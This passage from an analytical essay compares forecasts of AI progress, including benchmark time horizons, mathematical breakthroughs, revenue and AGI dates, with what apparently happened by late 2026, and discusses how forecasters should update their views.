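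Todd's errors help explain the pattern. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as small, although it can represent as much technical progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Todd's review is informal. He chose which forecasts to compare, and company leaders' forecasts are often vague enough for a generous reader to count them as nearly right. The review also covers a period when progress happened to be fast. The same method applied to 1965–1985 would have favoured Simon's most sceptical critics and made his own forecasts look reckless. Still, the errors Todd found were large, and most were in the same direction. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP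 or employment yet.

LEAP's forecast of the time horizon was out of date almost immediately. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May. At the start of that period, the longest 80% horizon on METR's list was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

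Later measurements make the forecast look even lower. The working week in METR's November update is probably a 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is still about 5.5 times the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, a 40-hour week corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours. That is twice what the experts expected for the end of 2026 and close to the eight hours they expected by 2030.

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these seven problems, or help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which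 concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed two months later.

A success cannot by itself refute a 60% forecast, but its timing can be evidence against what the forecasters probably believed. If the yearly chance were constant from mid-2025 to the end of 2040, a total of 60% would imply only about an 8% chance by November 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

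The enthusiasts also made mistakes. According to a reader in the forum thread about GPT-5, *AI 2027* put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The reader doubted that any model would reach that level in 2025 and was right, since the figure was still 1.5 hours the following April. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028.

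### The range of dates at the end of 2026

Forecasts for the most advanced milestones now differ by more than twenty years.

| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI on sale, with most of the panel agreeing | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | A system that passes a set list of tests | Early 2030s |
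| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| AI Futures forecasters, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| AI Futures forecasters, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. Its main AGI question requires one system to pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, write programs, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A system that could do everything but the robot task would fail, so the forecast dates may partly reflect how long forecasters expect robotics to take.

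The AI Futures forecasters put their milestone about two decades earlier than LEAP's panel puts its own, and differences in definition explain little of that gap. Neither milestone includes physical work, and the AI Futures one is harder in that it requires AI to beat the very best people. Timing explains part of the gap, since LEAP's panel answered before GPT-6 Astra, the mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic.

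Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about whether AI that speeds up AI research will produce better AI that speeds it up further. Suppose AGI needs ten more years of research at the old pace. If AI keeps the pace at a constant 1.7 times the old one, the work takes about six years. If the multiplier starts at 1.7 and doubles every year, it takes less than three. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Models did badly on judgement in METR's November tests, and judgement is a large part of choosing what to study.

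People inside AI companies mostly expect AGI soon. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, says these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Employees know about unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations at stake. *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to dismiss as marketing because it asks the US government to help develop ways to slow the work down.

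METR's report on Anthropic also changed minds outside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that it had moved many people towards earlier dates. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback described above.) Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported later in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Public revisions like these deserve some weight because they are embarrassing to make. But many of these people read the same report, so their revisions are not independent evidence.

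Figures from OpenAI the same month support a more cautious view, as its agents still failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used OpenAI's data to estimate a time horizon for this real work and compared it with one projected from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the projected horizon for the same models was 33 times longer. Naam estimated OpenAI's real-work horizon at about 12 minutes, compared with a projection of 26.7 hours for the best models in September.

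Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would look very short even if it did well on the feasible tasks. Naam lists this objection himself, along with the possibility that Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI.

Naam's further claim, that the real-work horizon is growing much more slowly than projected, is less clear. OpenAI's success rate on two- to four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% in seven months. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, the horizon grew 3.6-fold in that time, doubling every 3.8 months, which is almost the same rate as METR's benchmark horizon. This calculation assumes that staff handed over similar tasks in March and October, but they may well have learned which tasks suit an agent. If the two rates are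 equal, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 19 months, which is not a reason to expect AGI decades later.

### From benchmark scores to a date for AGI

In the 2025 results, the survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. But the AI Futures Project found that people who expected it by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, so the forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks gives little reason to favor the earlier date.

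Forecasters can agree about near-term test results and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose two forecasters both expect a model to score 40% on a mathematics test by December. One thinks that a system able to do such mathematics will soon do most other work, and forecasts AGI by 2030. The other thinks that the test leaves out nearly everything that makes jobs difficult, and forecasts 2060. If the model scores 40%, both were right about the test, but the result doesn't help show which of them is right about AGI.

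Underestimates are more informative, but only for some forecasters. Someone who expects AGI in nine years because the time horizon doubles every seven months should cut that to about five years on learning that it doubles every four. Someone who forecasts a late date because they doubt AI's judgement or ability to learn on the job has much less reason to change it. Forecasters of this second kind should give more weight to the mathematical proofs than to the benchmark scores, since many of them had expected AI to be unable to produce original ideas.

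Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, because customers spend their own money and can stop, but it does not measure generality. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, reached a revenue rate of $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release, and a company could earn far more than that from one kind of work. No one knows how much revenue AGI would bring in, either. People around the world earn more than $50 trillion a year from work, so $100 billion is about 0.2% of that. If revenue kept growing fivefold every year, it would match all those earnings in about four years, which is more a reason to doubt the extrapolation than to expect AGI by 2030.

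Tests of ordinary work would separate the two forecasters better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the organisation's own work and found that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. Such tests are too new to show how fast models are catching up.

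The forecasts for 2027 will soon provide some evidence, though more if they come true than if they fail. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, and another gives 2%. If it happens, the odds favouring the first forecaster's view over the second's rise 25-fold. Otherwise they fall only by about half, because the first forecaster also gave a 50% chance that it wouldn't happen.
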